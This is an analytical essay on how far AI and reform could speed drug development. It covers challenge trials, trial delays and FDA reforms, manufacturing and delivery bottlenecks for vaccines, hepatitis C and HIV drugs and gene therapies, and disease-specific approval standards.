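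Wiener Zeitung's *Freiwillig mit Sars-CoV-2 infiziert* (2021, in German) reports that Germany's association of research-based drug companies rejected the trials as unethical and warned that results from young, healthy people might not apply to older or chronically ill people. The biologist William Haseltine argued that infecting volunteers was unnecessary because millions of vaccinated people would soon supply real-world data. That was a strong objection in 2021, but it would not have applied in the summer of 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines worked. The immunologist Josef Penninger pointed out that vaccine trials also expose healthy people to risk. He admitted that deliberate infection raises ethical questions, but thought researchers needed the data.

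In a survey of 242 health-professions students in Vietnam, respondents found challenge studies less acceptable than ordinary trials (Kestelyn, 2026, *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*). They were more willing to take part if researchers guaranteed rescue treatment and long-term compensation for any harm.

### Dengue, hepatitis C and new COVID vaccines

Dengue studies show both the value and the danger of deliberately infecting volunteers. Kalimuddin and colleagues describe a study in which vaccinated volunteers became sicker than unvaccinated ones after being infected. Researchers would much rather discover that risk in a small, closely watched group than in thousands of children. In Thailand, researchers used a weakened virus they expected to cause little more than a rash, but four of the first five volunteers developed symptoms of dengue, possibly because earlier infections with related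 viruses had primed their immune systems. A dose that is safe in one country may therefore need testing again in another.

Researchers in Bangladesh gave the same weakened virus to 192 adults 6, 12 or 24 months after vaccination, and none developed a dengue-like illness. This design can show whether protection lasts up to two years. Regulators do not currently accept dengue challenge data as the basis for a license, although some told the symposium they would consider it alongside field trials.

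Hepatitis C has become a plausible candidate for deliberate infection because pills now cure almost everyone. *Hepatitis C Virus Vaccine Research* also cites the lack of good animal models and the difficulty of running large trials among people at high risk. But natural strains grow poorly in the laboratory, and *Approaches, Progress, and Challenges to Hepatitis C Vaccine Development* notes that infecting volunteers with patients' plasma could transmit other germs. A vaccine might allow a brief infection but prevent a chronic one, which doctors define as lasting six months. *Development approaches for vaccines against hepatitis C virus infections* notes that researchers would therefore have to leave volunteers untreated long enough to see the difference.

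COVID-19 challenge studies are moving from preparation to testing products. Interna Therapeutics (2026) announced in March that Oxford would test the company's preventive nasal spray by exposing volunteers to the virus. MUSICC, an international project to develop vaccines that block infection, began recruiting for its second challenge study in August.

### How much disease the method could reach

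A challenge trial doesn't replace most safety testing. If none of 68 vaccinated volunteers suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 23, by the rule of three. Before licensing Vaxchora, the FDA reviewed safety data from more than 3,000 vaccinated people.

The method is also limited to infections that researchers can cure or that pose little danger to volunteers. By a rough count from the 2019 Global Burden of Disease study, infections account for about a sixth of the healthy years people lose to illness and early death. Leaving out HIV, which has no practical cure, and tuberculosis, which takes months to treat, reduces that to about an eighth. Even this is an upper limit, because many of the remaining infections have no tested challenge strain. Deliberate infection could therefore help achieve what Amodei predicts for infectious disease, but it would not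 directly help with most of what he predicts for cancer, heart disease or aging.

Chronic diseases have no real equivalent to deliberate infection. Researchers cannot ethically give healthy people cancer or Alzheimer's, but they can briefly imitate some symptoms of chronic disease. For example, people with mild asthma inhale an allergen so that researchers can measure within hours whether a drug keeps their airways open. Healthy volunteers can also take scopolamine, a drug that temporarily impairs memory, followed by a possible Alzheimer's treatment. If their memory recovers, the treatment probably acts on the same chemical signals in the brain as scopolamine, but it may do nothing to slow the disease.

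## How much delay could better-run trials and faster regulators remove?

In a challenge trial, researchers choose the day they expose volunteers to the germ. In most other trials, they have much less control over timing. Months can pass before the first patient takes the drug, and more months can pass after the last patient stops taking it. Better management could remove much of this time without any advance in biology.

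### Where the months go

Complete timelines of ordinary trials are hard to find, so the table combines several sources. Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge* gives the time to write a protocol, the detailed plan for a trial. The time to open a trial at hospitals comes from the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) and a law firm's summary, McDermott's *HHS launches Operation TrialBlazer*. The data-cleaning time comes from a 2017 survey by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development and the software company Veeva. The review times are the FDA's targets for new drugs. RECOVERY is a British COVID-19 trial discussed below.

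| Part of the calendar | Length | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | 6–12 months | Institutions |
| Site contracts and ethics review | From over 160 days to 13 months | Institutions |
| Recruitment | 3.5 months (Pfizer's COVID vaccine) to 3.5 years (A4) | Institutions and the supply of suitable patients |
| Treatment and follow-up | 28 days (RECOVERY) to 240 weeks (A4) | Biology and statistics |
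| Data cleaning and analysis | 36 days for cleaning alone; 8 days for both in RECOVERY | Institutions |
| Gaps between phases | Perhaps 7 months in total, as estimated below | Institutions |
| FDA review | 8 months (priority) or 12 months (standard) | Institutions |

Ethics review takes so long partly because hospitals repeat it. In American trials without federal funding, each hospital typically has its own board review the same protocol. The FDA may require a single board for each trial, but BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that making such a rule can take more than a year. Britain already has national templates for trial contracts, which companies and hospitals can use instead of drafting their own.

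Some of the delay in trials protects people. In London in 2006, six healthy men received the experimental antibody TGN1412 within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. Researchers now usually give a new drug to one volunteer and watch for a reaction before giving it to the next.

### Is almost half of development "dead time"?

Marty Makary, who led the FDA until 2026, claimed that paperwork and data transfers take up almost half the time between a Phase 1 trial and an application for approval, Swissinfo reports. Using the averages given earlier, the path from Phase 1 to approval takes 10.5 years, including 1.6 years of review, which leaves 8.9 years before the application. If paperwork and data transfers took up 45% of that time, they would account for about four years.

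But the median trials in the three phases add up to 8.3 years, which leaves only about seven months for the gaps between them. These figures are rough, but most of Makary's four years would have to fall within the trials, between the first enrollment and the last measurement. Slow recruitment happens during that period, whereas most contract work and final data cleaning happen outside it. His figure is therefore plausible if it includes slow recruitment but doubtful if it covers only paperwork.

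### Real-time trials

On 28 April 2026, the FDA announced that it had started receiving results from a trial still in progress. The trial, AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE, is a Phase 2 study in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen was still choosing hospitals for a second trial, STREAM-SCLC, a Phase 1b study of small cell lung cancer.

The company and the FDA first agree on which outcomes and side effects to report. Software from Paradigm Health then sends these to the agency as the trial proceeds. Makary said at the launch that reviewers can see immediately when a tumor shrinks or a patient develops a fever (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*). Normally, companies collect, analyze and package the data at the end of each phase.

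The FDA hopes to shrink or eliminate the gap between phases, but its announcement did not estimate how much time this would save. By the rough calculation above, it might save about seven months over a whole program. The agency planned to choose participants for a wider pilot in August. On 3 November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that real-time reporting had yet to be shown to shorten development meaningfully. Companies and academics had asked the FDA to set specific goals and measures for the pilot, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Without them, it will be hard to tell whether the pilot worked.

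In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), two lawyers who advise drug companies, doubt that slow data are the main problem. They say raw data often mislead until someone has corrected errors and found out what else happened to the patients. They also ask how the FDA could discuss a warning sign with a company that isn't supposed to know the results yet.

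If researchers test the data on a useless drug five times as they accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive rises from the usual 5% to about 14%, and with ten tests to about 19%. Statisticians can keep the total at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each test, but the trial then needs somewhat more patients. False positives matter less in early trials, which rarely serve as final proof.

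### Other changes in Washington

On 30 September 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, announced a five-year program called SURPASS. Through ARPA-H, the department will fund teams to build continuous trials without separate phases, analyze the data as they arrive and automate the paperwork. The program's manager, Daria Fedyukina, said "There's no reason why we cannot cut timeline in half or more," but also said the savings were hard to quantify (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). Halving the timeline is still only a target, and summaries of proposals were not due until 30 November (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, 2026, *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs*).

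A companion project, STACK, will use AI to help hospitals with no research experience start running trials. Two other projects aim to make medical data easier to use and to help patients share their own.

Reviewers can work much faster when they concentrate on one product. The FDA authorized Pfizer's COVID vaccine three weeks after the company applied. In 2025 it introduced vouchers for selected drugs, promising to review those drugs in one or two months. Reviewing every drug this quickly would take more people. The agency lost more than 3,000 staff in 2025, according to BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials*, and hopes to hire about 2,200.

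An HHS policy published on 30 October 2026 lets pharmacies prepare six unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids that many people take for "wellness", although FDA scientists had warned of large gaps in the evidence. The policy does not speed up trials, and Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) argues that it weakens the incentive to test such products.

### Eighty-nine days to an answer

The RECOVERY trial is the best evidence that good organization can speed up trials. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. Eighty-nine days later, on 16 June, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Horby and colleagues (2021) compared 2,104 patients hospitalized with Covid-19 who received the drug with 4,321 who did not. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group had died, compared with 25.7% of the others. Among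 patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%.

Doctors at 176 hospital organizations enrolled patients during ordinary care by filling in a short online form. A computer assigned the treatment, and the researchers tracked deaths partly through National Health Service records. The first grant was £2.1 million, or less than £200 for each of the roughly 11,500 people who had joined the whole trial by June. That figure excludes the pay of hospital staff, which the health service was already covering.

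The trial complicates Amodei's view that small effects make trials slow, because it took only three months to prove dexamethasone's modest overall benefit. Evidence accumulated quickly because nearly 1,600 of the patients in the comparison died within 28 days, and few diseases produce evidence that fast. Doctors also knew dexamethasone's side effects from decades of use. A trial of a new drug for brittle bones would gather evidence more slowly, and doctors would not have decades of experience with the drug's side effects.

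### Sharing a control group and joining phases

RECOVERY tested several treatments against a shared control group, a design known as a platform trial. Suppose researchers want to test five drugs with 500 people in each group. Five separate trials need 5,000 people, while a platform trial needs 3,000, because one control group serves all five drugs. The hospitals are also already set up, so adding another drug takes less preparation than starting a new trial.

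Even better-run trials would still have to wait for patients' outcomes, as STAMPEDE, a British platform trial in prostate cancer, shows. Researchers opened it in 2005 and added the drug abiraterone in November 2011. They had recruited the 1,917 men for this comparison by January 2014, then spent more than three years waiting for outcomes. In 2017, James and colleagues reported that abiraterone had cut the death rate by 37%.

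Merck saved time on pembrolizumab, a cancer drug sold as Keytruda, by expanding a single trial. The trial began in 2011 as a small test of doses, and Merck kept adding groups until more than 1,200 patients had joined. The FDA approved the drug for melanoma in September 2014, less than four years after the first patient took it. This approach leaves no pause to reconsider, so a poorly chosen dose can go straight into the larger stage.

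### Starting the first trial in people

Countries differ in whose permission a company needs before it gives a new drug to people.

| Rules | Who must agree | Regulator's waiting period | Evidence on start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ethics board and FDA | 30 days | Ethics review, contracts and other steps can add 13 months |
| Australia, most early trials | Ethics committee, with notice to the regulator | None | About half the US time, according to interviews |
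| China, company trials | Ethics committee and regulator | About 30 days | Companies must start within 12 weeks |
| China, investigator-initiated trials | The hospital's own committees | None | Comparable US trials might take years to start |

The US and Chinese figures come from McDermott. Teslo's Australian comparison rests on informal interviews with industry leaders, not a matched set of trials. She reports that Australian ethics committees include scientists who judge the safety data, and that the regulator can still inspect or stop a study. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* acknowledges that China's investigator-initiated route, which researchers use for cell and gene therapies among others, gives up some oversight and quality control. Britain introduced a 14-day route in April 2026, but only for lower-risk trials, so a drug nobody has taken before is unlikely to qualify.

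The waiting period is about the same in the United States and China, so it explains little of the difference between them, and preparation matters more. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires. In September the agency also opened a pilot in which research institutions will help companies prepare their applications and the agency will review parts as they become ready.

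Saving a single year makes little difference to a 14-year path. Saving a year on each trial matters more when researchers need several early trials in a row, as they did with CAR-T therapy. The FDA (2026) says that first trials in people can take up to two years in the United States. Cutting two-year trials to one year would let a team run twice as many successive trials in a decade.

### What AI does for recruitment and paperwork

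The best evidence for AI in trial operations is a randomized comparison by Unlu and colleagues (2025), who divided about 4,500 possible candidates for a heart failure trial between staff who searched medical records by hand and staff who used a language model. Staff using the model found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35, while the others found 284 and enrolled 19. Enrollment nearly doubled, but the numbers are small and come from a single health system. More than 98% of the candidates in each group did not enroll, so searching records faster leaves most of the recruitment problem unsolved.

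TrialGPT, developed at the US National Institutes of Health, matches patients to trials almost as accurately as experts do and in 40% less time, Swissinfo reports. The 40% refers to time spent screening patients, not the months a trial spends recruiting. Most figures for site choice and paperwork still come from companies. Formation Bio claims to save up to half of a trial's time, but the claim covers only the tasks before and after treatment, according to *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026).

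Powerful AI could cut delays much further by drafting every contract, checking data as they arrive and answering a regulator's questions within minutes. But hospitals would still have to agree to the contracts, and patients would still have to volunteer.

### An eight-year program without idle time

Suppose two drugs each take eight years from preparing for Phase 1 to approval, and each Phase 1 volunteer takes part for a month. One drug treats an uncommon infection, and each patient needs six months of treatment and follow-up in Phases 2 and 3. The other prevents heart attacks, and each patient needs six months in Phase 2, which measures cholesterol, and 30 months in Phase 3. Heart patients are easier to find, so recruitment for the heart drug's trials takes less time.

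| Months | Infection | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and ethics review | 15 | 15 |
| Recruitment | 41 | 17 |
| Treatment and follow-up | 13 | 37 |
| Data cleaning and analysis | 6 | 6 |
| Gaps between phases | 9 | 9 |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **96** | **96** |
| Without contracts, cleaning, gaps and review | 54 | 54 |
| Same, with recruitment four times as fast | 23 | 41 |
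| Same, with instant recruitment | 13 | 37 |

The example's assumptions favor reform, because they treat 44% of each program as removable even before recruitment gets faster. Removing that time cuts both programs from eight years to four and a half. With faster recruitment as well, the infection drug could get close to the one year that Amodei allows, but the heart drug would still need more than three.

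Instant recruitment would also be dangerous. If 10,000 people started a new drug on the same day, all of them would have taken it before anyone saw the first serious side effect. When people join over several months, an independent committee can stop the trial while most of them are still untreated.

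## How fast could a proven cure be made and delivered?

Amodei thinks medicine has a good record of delivering what it develops, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The recent evidence is mixed. Health workers gave about 9 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, but in roughly a decade a cure for hepatitis C has reached only a fifth of the people who need it.

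### Tablets, tanks and single-patient batches

Chemists make the active ingredient of most pills through a series of reactions, and one machine can press several hundred thousand tablets an hour. Antibodies come from living cells, usually hamster cells. Workers thaw the cells, grow them for weeks in larger and larger tanks, and keep them in a final tank for about two more weeks. They then purify the antibody and fill it into vials or syringes without letting in germs, a step called sterile filling.

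For an mRNA vaccine, enzymes copy a DNA template into RNA within hours, and machines wrap the RNA in tiny droplets of fat. Pfizer's COVID vaccine contains 30 micrograms of RNA per dose, so 15 kilograms is enough for 500 million doses. Many gene therapies instead rely on a modified virus, called a viral vector, that manufacturers have to grow in tanks of cells. For a patient-specific cell therapy such as CAR-T, manufacturers have to make a separate batch from each patient's own cells.

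The figures below are rough industry norms, and individual products can differ widely.

| Product | Time to make and test a batch | Patients per batch | Time to build and license a new plant | Usual bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | Weeks to months | Up to millions | 2–4 years | Active ingredient |
| Antibody | 3–6 months | Thousands or more | 4–5 years | Large tanks, sterile filling |
| mRNA vaccine | About 2 months | Up to millions | 2–3 years | Fats for the droplets, sterile filling |
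| Viral-vector gene therapy | Several months | A few to hundreds | 3–5 years | Viral vector |
| Patient's own cells | 2 weeks to 6 months | 1 | 2–4 years | Trained staff |

Converting a plant is much faster than building one. BioNTech bought a working factory in Marburg, Germany, in the autumn of 2020, and European regulators cleared it to make vaccine the following March. Companies can also start building before a drug's trials end, if they accept that the money may be wasted.

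### When factories set the pace

COVID-19 vaccination has been the fastest large rollout of a new medical product. The approximate totals below come from Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford.

| End of month, 2021 | Doses given worldwide so far | Average per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.1 billion | – |
| March | 0.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
| June | 3.1 billion | 0.8 billion |
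| September | 6.3 billion | 1.1 billion |
| December | 9.2 billion | 1.0 billion |

Part of the increase came from faster production. In early 2021 Pfizer said it was cutting the time to make and test a batch from 110 days to about 60. Many of the other doses were Chinese vaccines made by older methods.

Poor countries waited much longer for COVID vaccines. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Rich governments had ordered early, and India, a major supplier, had restricted exports for much of the year. A year later vaccine was no longer scarce, but the share in low-income countries was still only about a quarter. The main obstacles by then were a lack of clinics, staff and refrigeration, and weak demand from people who saw COVID as a minor threat.

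GLP-1 obesity drugs, which imitate a gut hormone, ran short even in the richest countries. The FDA listed Wegovy, the weight-loss version of semaglutide, as in shortage in March 2022 and declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, almost three years later. The shortage of Eli Lilly's tirzepatide lasted about two years. Filling the injection pens was a major bottleneck.

Money could not quickly remove the bottleneck in filling capacity. Novo Holdings, which controls Wegovy's maker, Novo Nordisk, agreed in 2024 to buy the manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion, and Novo Nordisk took over three of Catalent's filling plants for $11 billion. That year Novo Nordisk also announced a $4.1 billion filling plant in North Carolina, which it expected to finish in stages between 2027 and 2029.

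Better forecasting might have helped more. The main trials of Wegovy began in 2018, three years before its approval, and a company that had foreseen the demand could have started building factories then. An AI that predicted which drugs would succeed and how many people would want them could let companies start building earlier, though someone would still have to risk billions of dollars on the forecast.

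### A cheap cure that most patients have not received

Hepatitis C is a harder case for Amodei because the cure is only a course of pills, which works in about 95% of patients, according to WHO. The first of these drugs cost $84,000 per course in the United States, but some poorer countries now pay less than $100 for a generic course.

WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2026* counts 68 million people who have been eligible for treatment since 2015 and estimates that 20% of them have received it. EMJ's *Viral Hepatitis Deaths Increased Despite Prevention Progress* adds that between 2015 and 2024, 24 million people received a diagnosis and 13 million took the drugs. These estimates are uncertain. *The burden of chronic hepatitis B and C in 2022* had earlier put the number diagnosed at 25.7 million.

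A simple multiplication shows where patients drop out:

share cured = share diagnosed × share of those treated × share of those cured

Roughly 35% of people with hepatitis C have been diagnosed, 54% of those have been treated, and treatment cures 95% of those who get it, so about 18% of all infected people have been cured. A perfect drug would raise that share only to 19%. Treating everyone already diagnosed would raise it to about a third, and going further would require finding the tens of millions of people who do not know they are infected. Most of them feel well for years and have no reason to ask for a test.

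People also keep catching hepatitis C. There were 0.9 million new infections in 2024, only 8% fewer than in 2015, and nearly half were among people who inject drugs. The number of people living with the virus still fell by 20% over that period, or about 1.3 million a year. At that pace, it would take another 36 years for the remaining 47 million to fall to zero.

Egypt did far better, testing almost 50 million people in seven months and offering free treatment to those who were infected (Waked et al., 2020). This supports Amodei's view that good planning can speed up delivery, and he expects AI to improve both planning and transport. But Egypt's success also depended on a government that decided to pay for the program and had enough health workers to run it.

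HIV treatment in Eswatini shows that a poor health system can eventually reach almost everyone. allAfrica's *In Eswatini, an HIV Breakthrough Delivered* reports that 98% of people with HIV there know they have it, 98% of those are on treatment, and the treatment suppresses the virus in 98% of those who take it, so treatment is working for 94% of all infected people. Reaching this level took more than two decades, and for nearly ten years most people in the region could not afford the drugs.

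### Lenacapavir, from approval to Africa in five months

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, has avoided much of that early delay. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025, and clinics in Eswatini had doses by November. According to Gilead, which makes the drug, no earlier HIV prevention drug had reached sub-Saharan Africa in the year of its US approval.

Gilead licensed six generic manufacturers eight months before its HIV prevention drug was approved, according to *A Generic HIV Prevention Drug Arrives in Zambia* (Ungar, 2026). The Global Fund, which pays for treatment and prevention of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries, also placed orders before approval, at its own risk, because manufacturing takes so long. The first generic doses reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, after the FDA cleared them that month. They should cost about $40 per person a year, compared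 with a US list price of about $28,000 for the original.

Supply is still small compared with need. Reuters' *Global Fund expands commitment to improve access to HIV drug* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the first deliveries had reached nine African countries, and the Global Fund and the US government had raised their goal from 2 million people to 3 million by 2028. Doctors Without Borders called the extra million a tiny fraction of what was needed. About 2.4% of women like those in the drug's first large prevention trial would have caught HIV each year without it. At that rate, protecting 3 million people at once would prevent about 72,000 infections a year, or 5–6% of the 1.3 million worldwide. Gilead expects large-scale generic supply to begin in 2027, two years after approval.

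Two injections a year also make it easier to stay protected. One young woman in Eswatini told allAfrica that she had found it difficult to keep taking daily pills. Stopping early is common with other long-term drugs too. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of Americans without diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug stopped within a year, compared with 47% of those with diabetes. Cost, side effects and shortages all contributed.

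Patients would not have to stay on treatment after a one-time cure, but they would still have to agree to take it. Amodei worries that some people will refuse AI-enabled medicine and does not think it ethical to force them, although he expects most to accept it eventually. He also hopes that AI will help patients keep up with psychological treatments. Similar coaching might help people who forget their pills, but it would do less for those who stop because they cannot pay.

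### One product for each patient

Casgevy, the first approved medicine to use CRISPR gene editing, treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassemia, two inherited blood disorders. A hospital collects blood stem cells from the patient, sometimes in several sessions, and the manufacturer, Vertex, then needs up to six months to edit and test them. Before returning the cells, doctors destroy the patient's old bone marrow with chemotherapy. Most patients then spend four to six weeks in the hospital while the edited cells take hold.

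The FDA approved the sickle cell gene therapy Casgevy in December 2023, but more than half a year later nobody outside a trial had received it, according to BioSpace's *Vertex, CRISPR Set Lofty Goal for Casgevy Gene Therapy* (2026). Hospitals had to prepare first, and by August 2024 Vertex had 35 centers ready, according to BioSpace's *Patients At Last Begin Receiving Vertex-CRISPR and Bluebird Sickle Cell Gene Therapies*. *Vertex Has Cured 69 Sickle Cell Patients in 30 Months* (2026), from the newsletter Live in the Future, counts five people treated in 2024. BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction* (2026) reports 64 more in 2025, citing Vertex's own results.

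At approval, Vertex estimated that about 17,000 Americans were eligible. Even if all 69 of these patients were American, they would be only 0.4% of that group.

Much of the delay came between the steps. In autumn 2025, CRISPR Therapeutics (2025), which developed Casgevy with Vertex, said doctors had referred nearly 300 patients. About 165 had finished their first cell collection, and 39 had received their edited cells. The US price of $2.2 million also led to long negotiations with insurers and governments.

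Some patients reasonably hesitate because the chemotherapy is dangerous and can cause infertility. Vertex (2025) reported that one of 13 young children treated for beta thalassemia in a trial died of complications linked to the chemotherapy.

The rollout has since sped up. More than 750 patients worldwide have started the process, according to CRISPR Therapeutics (2026). Vertex (2026) reported $99 million in Casgevy sales for the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. At the US price, those sales would cover 45 treatments, or about 180 a year. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because many countries pay less.

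Makers of CAR-T therapies have expanded capacity further. Johnson & Johnson and its partner Legend planned to be able to make Carvykti, their therapy for a blood cancer, for 10,000 patients a year by the end of 2025, less than four years after its approval.

### Treating 500 million people

Suppose an AI designs a one-time treatment that 500 million people need. If it is a single pill containing 100 milligrams of active ingredient, the whole supply would need 50 tonnes of that ingredient. The industry already makes many thousands of tonnes of common drugs each year, although a complicated molecule could be slow to produce. One press making 300,000 tablets an hour, running continuously, would make them all in ten weeks.

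Getting the pills to people could take much longer. Health workers gave about 25 million COVID vaccine doses a day in 2021, and at that rate 500 million people could take the pill within three weeks. But almost anyone could get a COVID vaccine without a diagnosis. If patients had to be found first, and the pill spread as slowly as the hepatitis C drugs did, only 100 million people would have taken it after ten years.

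If the treatment were made from each patient's own cells, factories would have to make 500 million separate batches. The table compares three levels of capacity. The last is a claim by Cellares, a California company that builds automated machines for cell therapy.

| Capacity | Patients per year | Years to treat 500 million | Increase needed to finish in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casgevy, late 2026 (estimate) | 180 | 2.8 million | 280,000-fold |
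| Carvykti, planned for end of 2025 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5,000-fold |
| One automated Cellares factory (company claim) | 40,000 | 12,500 | 1,250-fold |

Production could grow, but Casgevy's sixfold yearly growth would be much harder to sustain from a base of millions of patients than from a few dozen. If it did continue, the total number of patients treated would pass 500 million in the tenth year. Hospitals would have to grow as well. If every patient needed five weeks in the hospital, treating 50 million a year would fill almost 5 million beds at all times, roughly a fifth of the world's total.

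AI could help more by removing the need for a separate batch for each patient. CRISPR Therapeutics is testing CTX310, which edits a gene inside the liver using droplets that factories can make in bulk. In an early trial, a single course at the highest dose lowered LDL cholesterol by an average of 53%, and the reductions lasted through a year of follow-up. The company is also developing ways to edit blood stem cells and make CAR-T cells inside the body, though neither has reached human trials. If these methods work, a cell therapy could be made and given more like an mRNA vaccine, without collecting the patient's cells and perhaps without chemotherapy.

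### What robots could speed up, and what would still take time

Robots would help most in cell therapy plants, where skilled workers still do much of the handling. Closed machines can run day and night, process many patients' cells side by side, and reduce the risk that a worker contaminates a batch. AI could also schedule production, spot a failing batch early, and draft the documents a regulator needs to license a plant. It could speed up the design of a new plant, but crews would still have to build it and suppliers deliver the equipment, at least until robots could do that work.

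Testing also has some fixed delays. In the standard sterility test, technicians place samples in a nutrient liquid and wait 14 days to see whether anything grows. Newer tests detect chemical traces of growing microbes and can give an answer in a week or less, but they still have to wait for the microbes to grow. Testing only a few samples also gives little assurance. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a test of 20 vials will miss the problem 98% of the time. Regulators therefore depend mainly on evidence that the whole process keeps germs out, and an AI that monitored every step could strengthen that evidence.

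Stability tests, which show how long a medicine keeps, take longer. Under an international guideline, makers of new chemical drugs should have at least 12 months of storage data on three batches when they apply for approval. Today this rarely causes a delay because the batches can be stored while trials continue. If a drug went from first human dose to approval in the one year Amodei allows, its makers would have to produce those batches before the first trial began. Heating a drug speeds its breakdown and can reveal some problems within weeks, but proteins and other delicate products may break down differently when heated than when refrigerated.

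Regulators can authorize a product with a short shelf life and extend it later. Pfizer's COVID vaccine began with a shelf life of six months in ultra-cold storage, which the FDA extended to nine months in August 2021 as more results came in. But a shorter shelf life leaves less time for shipping, so more doses expire before they reach remote clinics.

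## How much evidence should society demand when AI promises cures?

Regulators who give a vaccine a short shelf life can extend it later, so their caution does little harm. Deciding whether to approve a drug is riskier, because they can either approve one that is useless or dangerous or hold back one that works. Demanding more evidence makes the first error rarer, but patients wait longer for good drugs.

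### Vioxx and streptokinase

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo (Bresalier and colleagues, 2005). Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

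Streptokinase, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks, is an example of the opposite error. Lau and colleagues (1992) pooled the results of its trials one by one, in the order they finished. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients showed that it saved lives. Researchers ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients by 1988, which barely changed the estimated benefit. US regulators did not approve the drug for routine use in heart attacks until the late 1980s. In GISSI, an Italian trial published in 1986, 10.7% of patients given streptokinase died within three weeks, compared with 13.0% of those not given it. At that rate, the delay led to about 2,300 avoidable deaths for every 100,000 patients who could have taken the drug.

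The delay happened partly because nobody had pooled the early trials, not only because of regulators. Checking data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false positive, so the evidence in 1973 was less certain than it looks now. Still, an AI that added each trial's results to a pooled analysis as the trial finished might have shortened the delay by years without testing any more patients.

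The people who died for lack of streptokinase looked like any other heart attack victims. Vioxx's victims did not stand out individually either, but millions of people were taking the drug, and a placebo group showed how many heart attacks to expect without it. When regulators hold back a good drug, few people take it, so there is little evidence of how much it would help everyone else. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that officials lean toward delay because the press and Congress punish them for approving a bad drug but seldom for holding back a good one. AIDS was an exception because activists made the people waiting for drugs hard to ignore. They protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency created accelerated approval four years later.

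### A different standard for each disease

At the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help and a 2.5% chance of appearing to harm. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked whether the 2.5% chance of appearing to help should be the same for every disease. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which weights the harm of each possible outcome by its probability.

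They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for death. For the side effects of a useless drug they used 0.07, based on US data about injuries from medical treatment. The harm of going without a good drug depends on the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The researchers assumed that each new drug had an even chance of working. They then calculated the trial size and false-positive rate that would minimize total expected harm, which included side effects during the trial and the small delay that each additional participant caused for all patients.

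Once the results are in, approving the drug does more good than harm on average if

chance that it works > 0.07 / (0.07 + severity)

The table shows this rule applied to six of the 25 diseases. The trials are for a drug with a modest effect, one-eighth of a standard deviation.

| Disease | Severity | Chance of working needed for approval | Best false-positive rate | People in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
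| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 2,054 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 2,600 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% | 3,690 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% | 4,056 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% | 4,774 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 4,828 |
| Usual standard, 90% power | – | – | 2.5% | 2,690 |

For 20 of the 25 diseases, the best rate was above 2.5%. The final version of the paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

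These results support more lenient approval standards, but mostly not smaller trials. Missing a good drug does so much harm in this model that nearly all the trials need about 98% power. Only the trials for pancreatic cancer, liver cancer and cirrhosis need fewer people than a standard trial with 90% power. The Alzheimer's trial needs about a thousand more.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working. If only one in ten pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the same calculation would put the best false-positive rate for a trial of the same size between 8% and 9% instead of 28%. The paper uses one figure for side effects across all diseases, although cancer drugs are often more toxic than average. It also leaves out the money spent on useless drugs and the difficulty of running later trials once patients can get a drug outside them.

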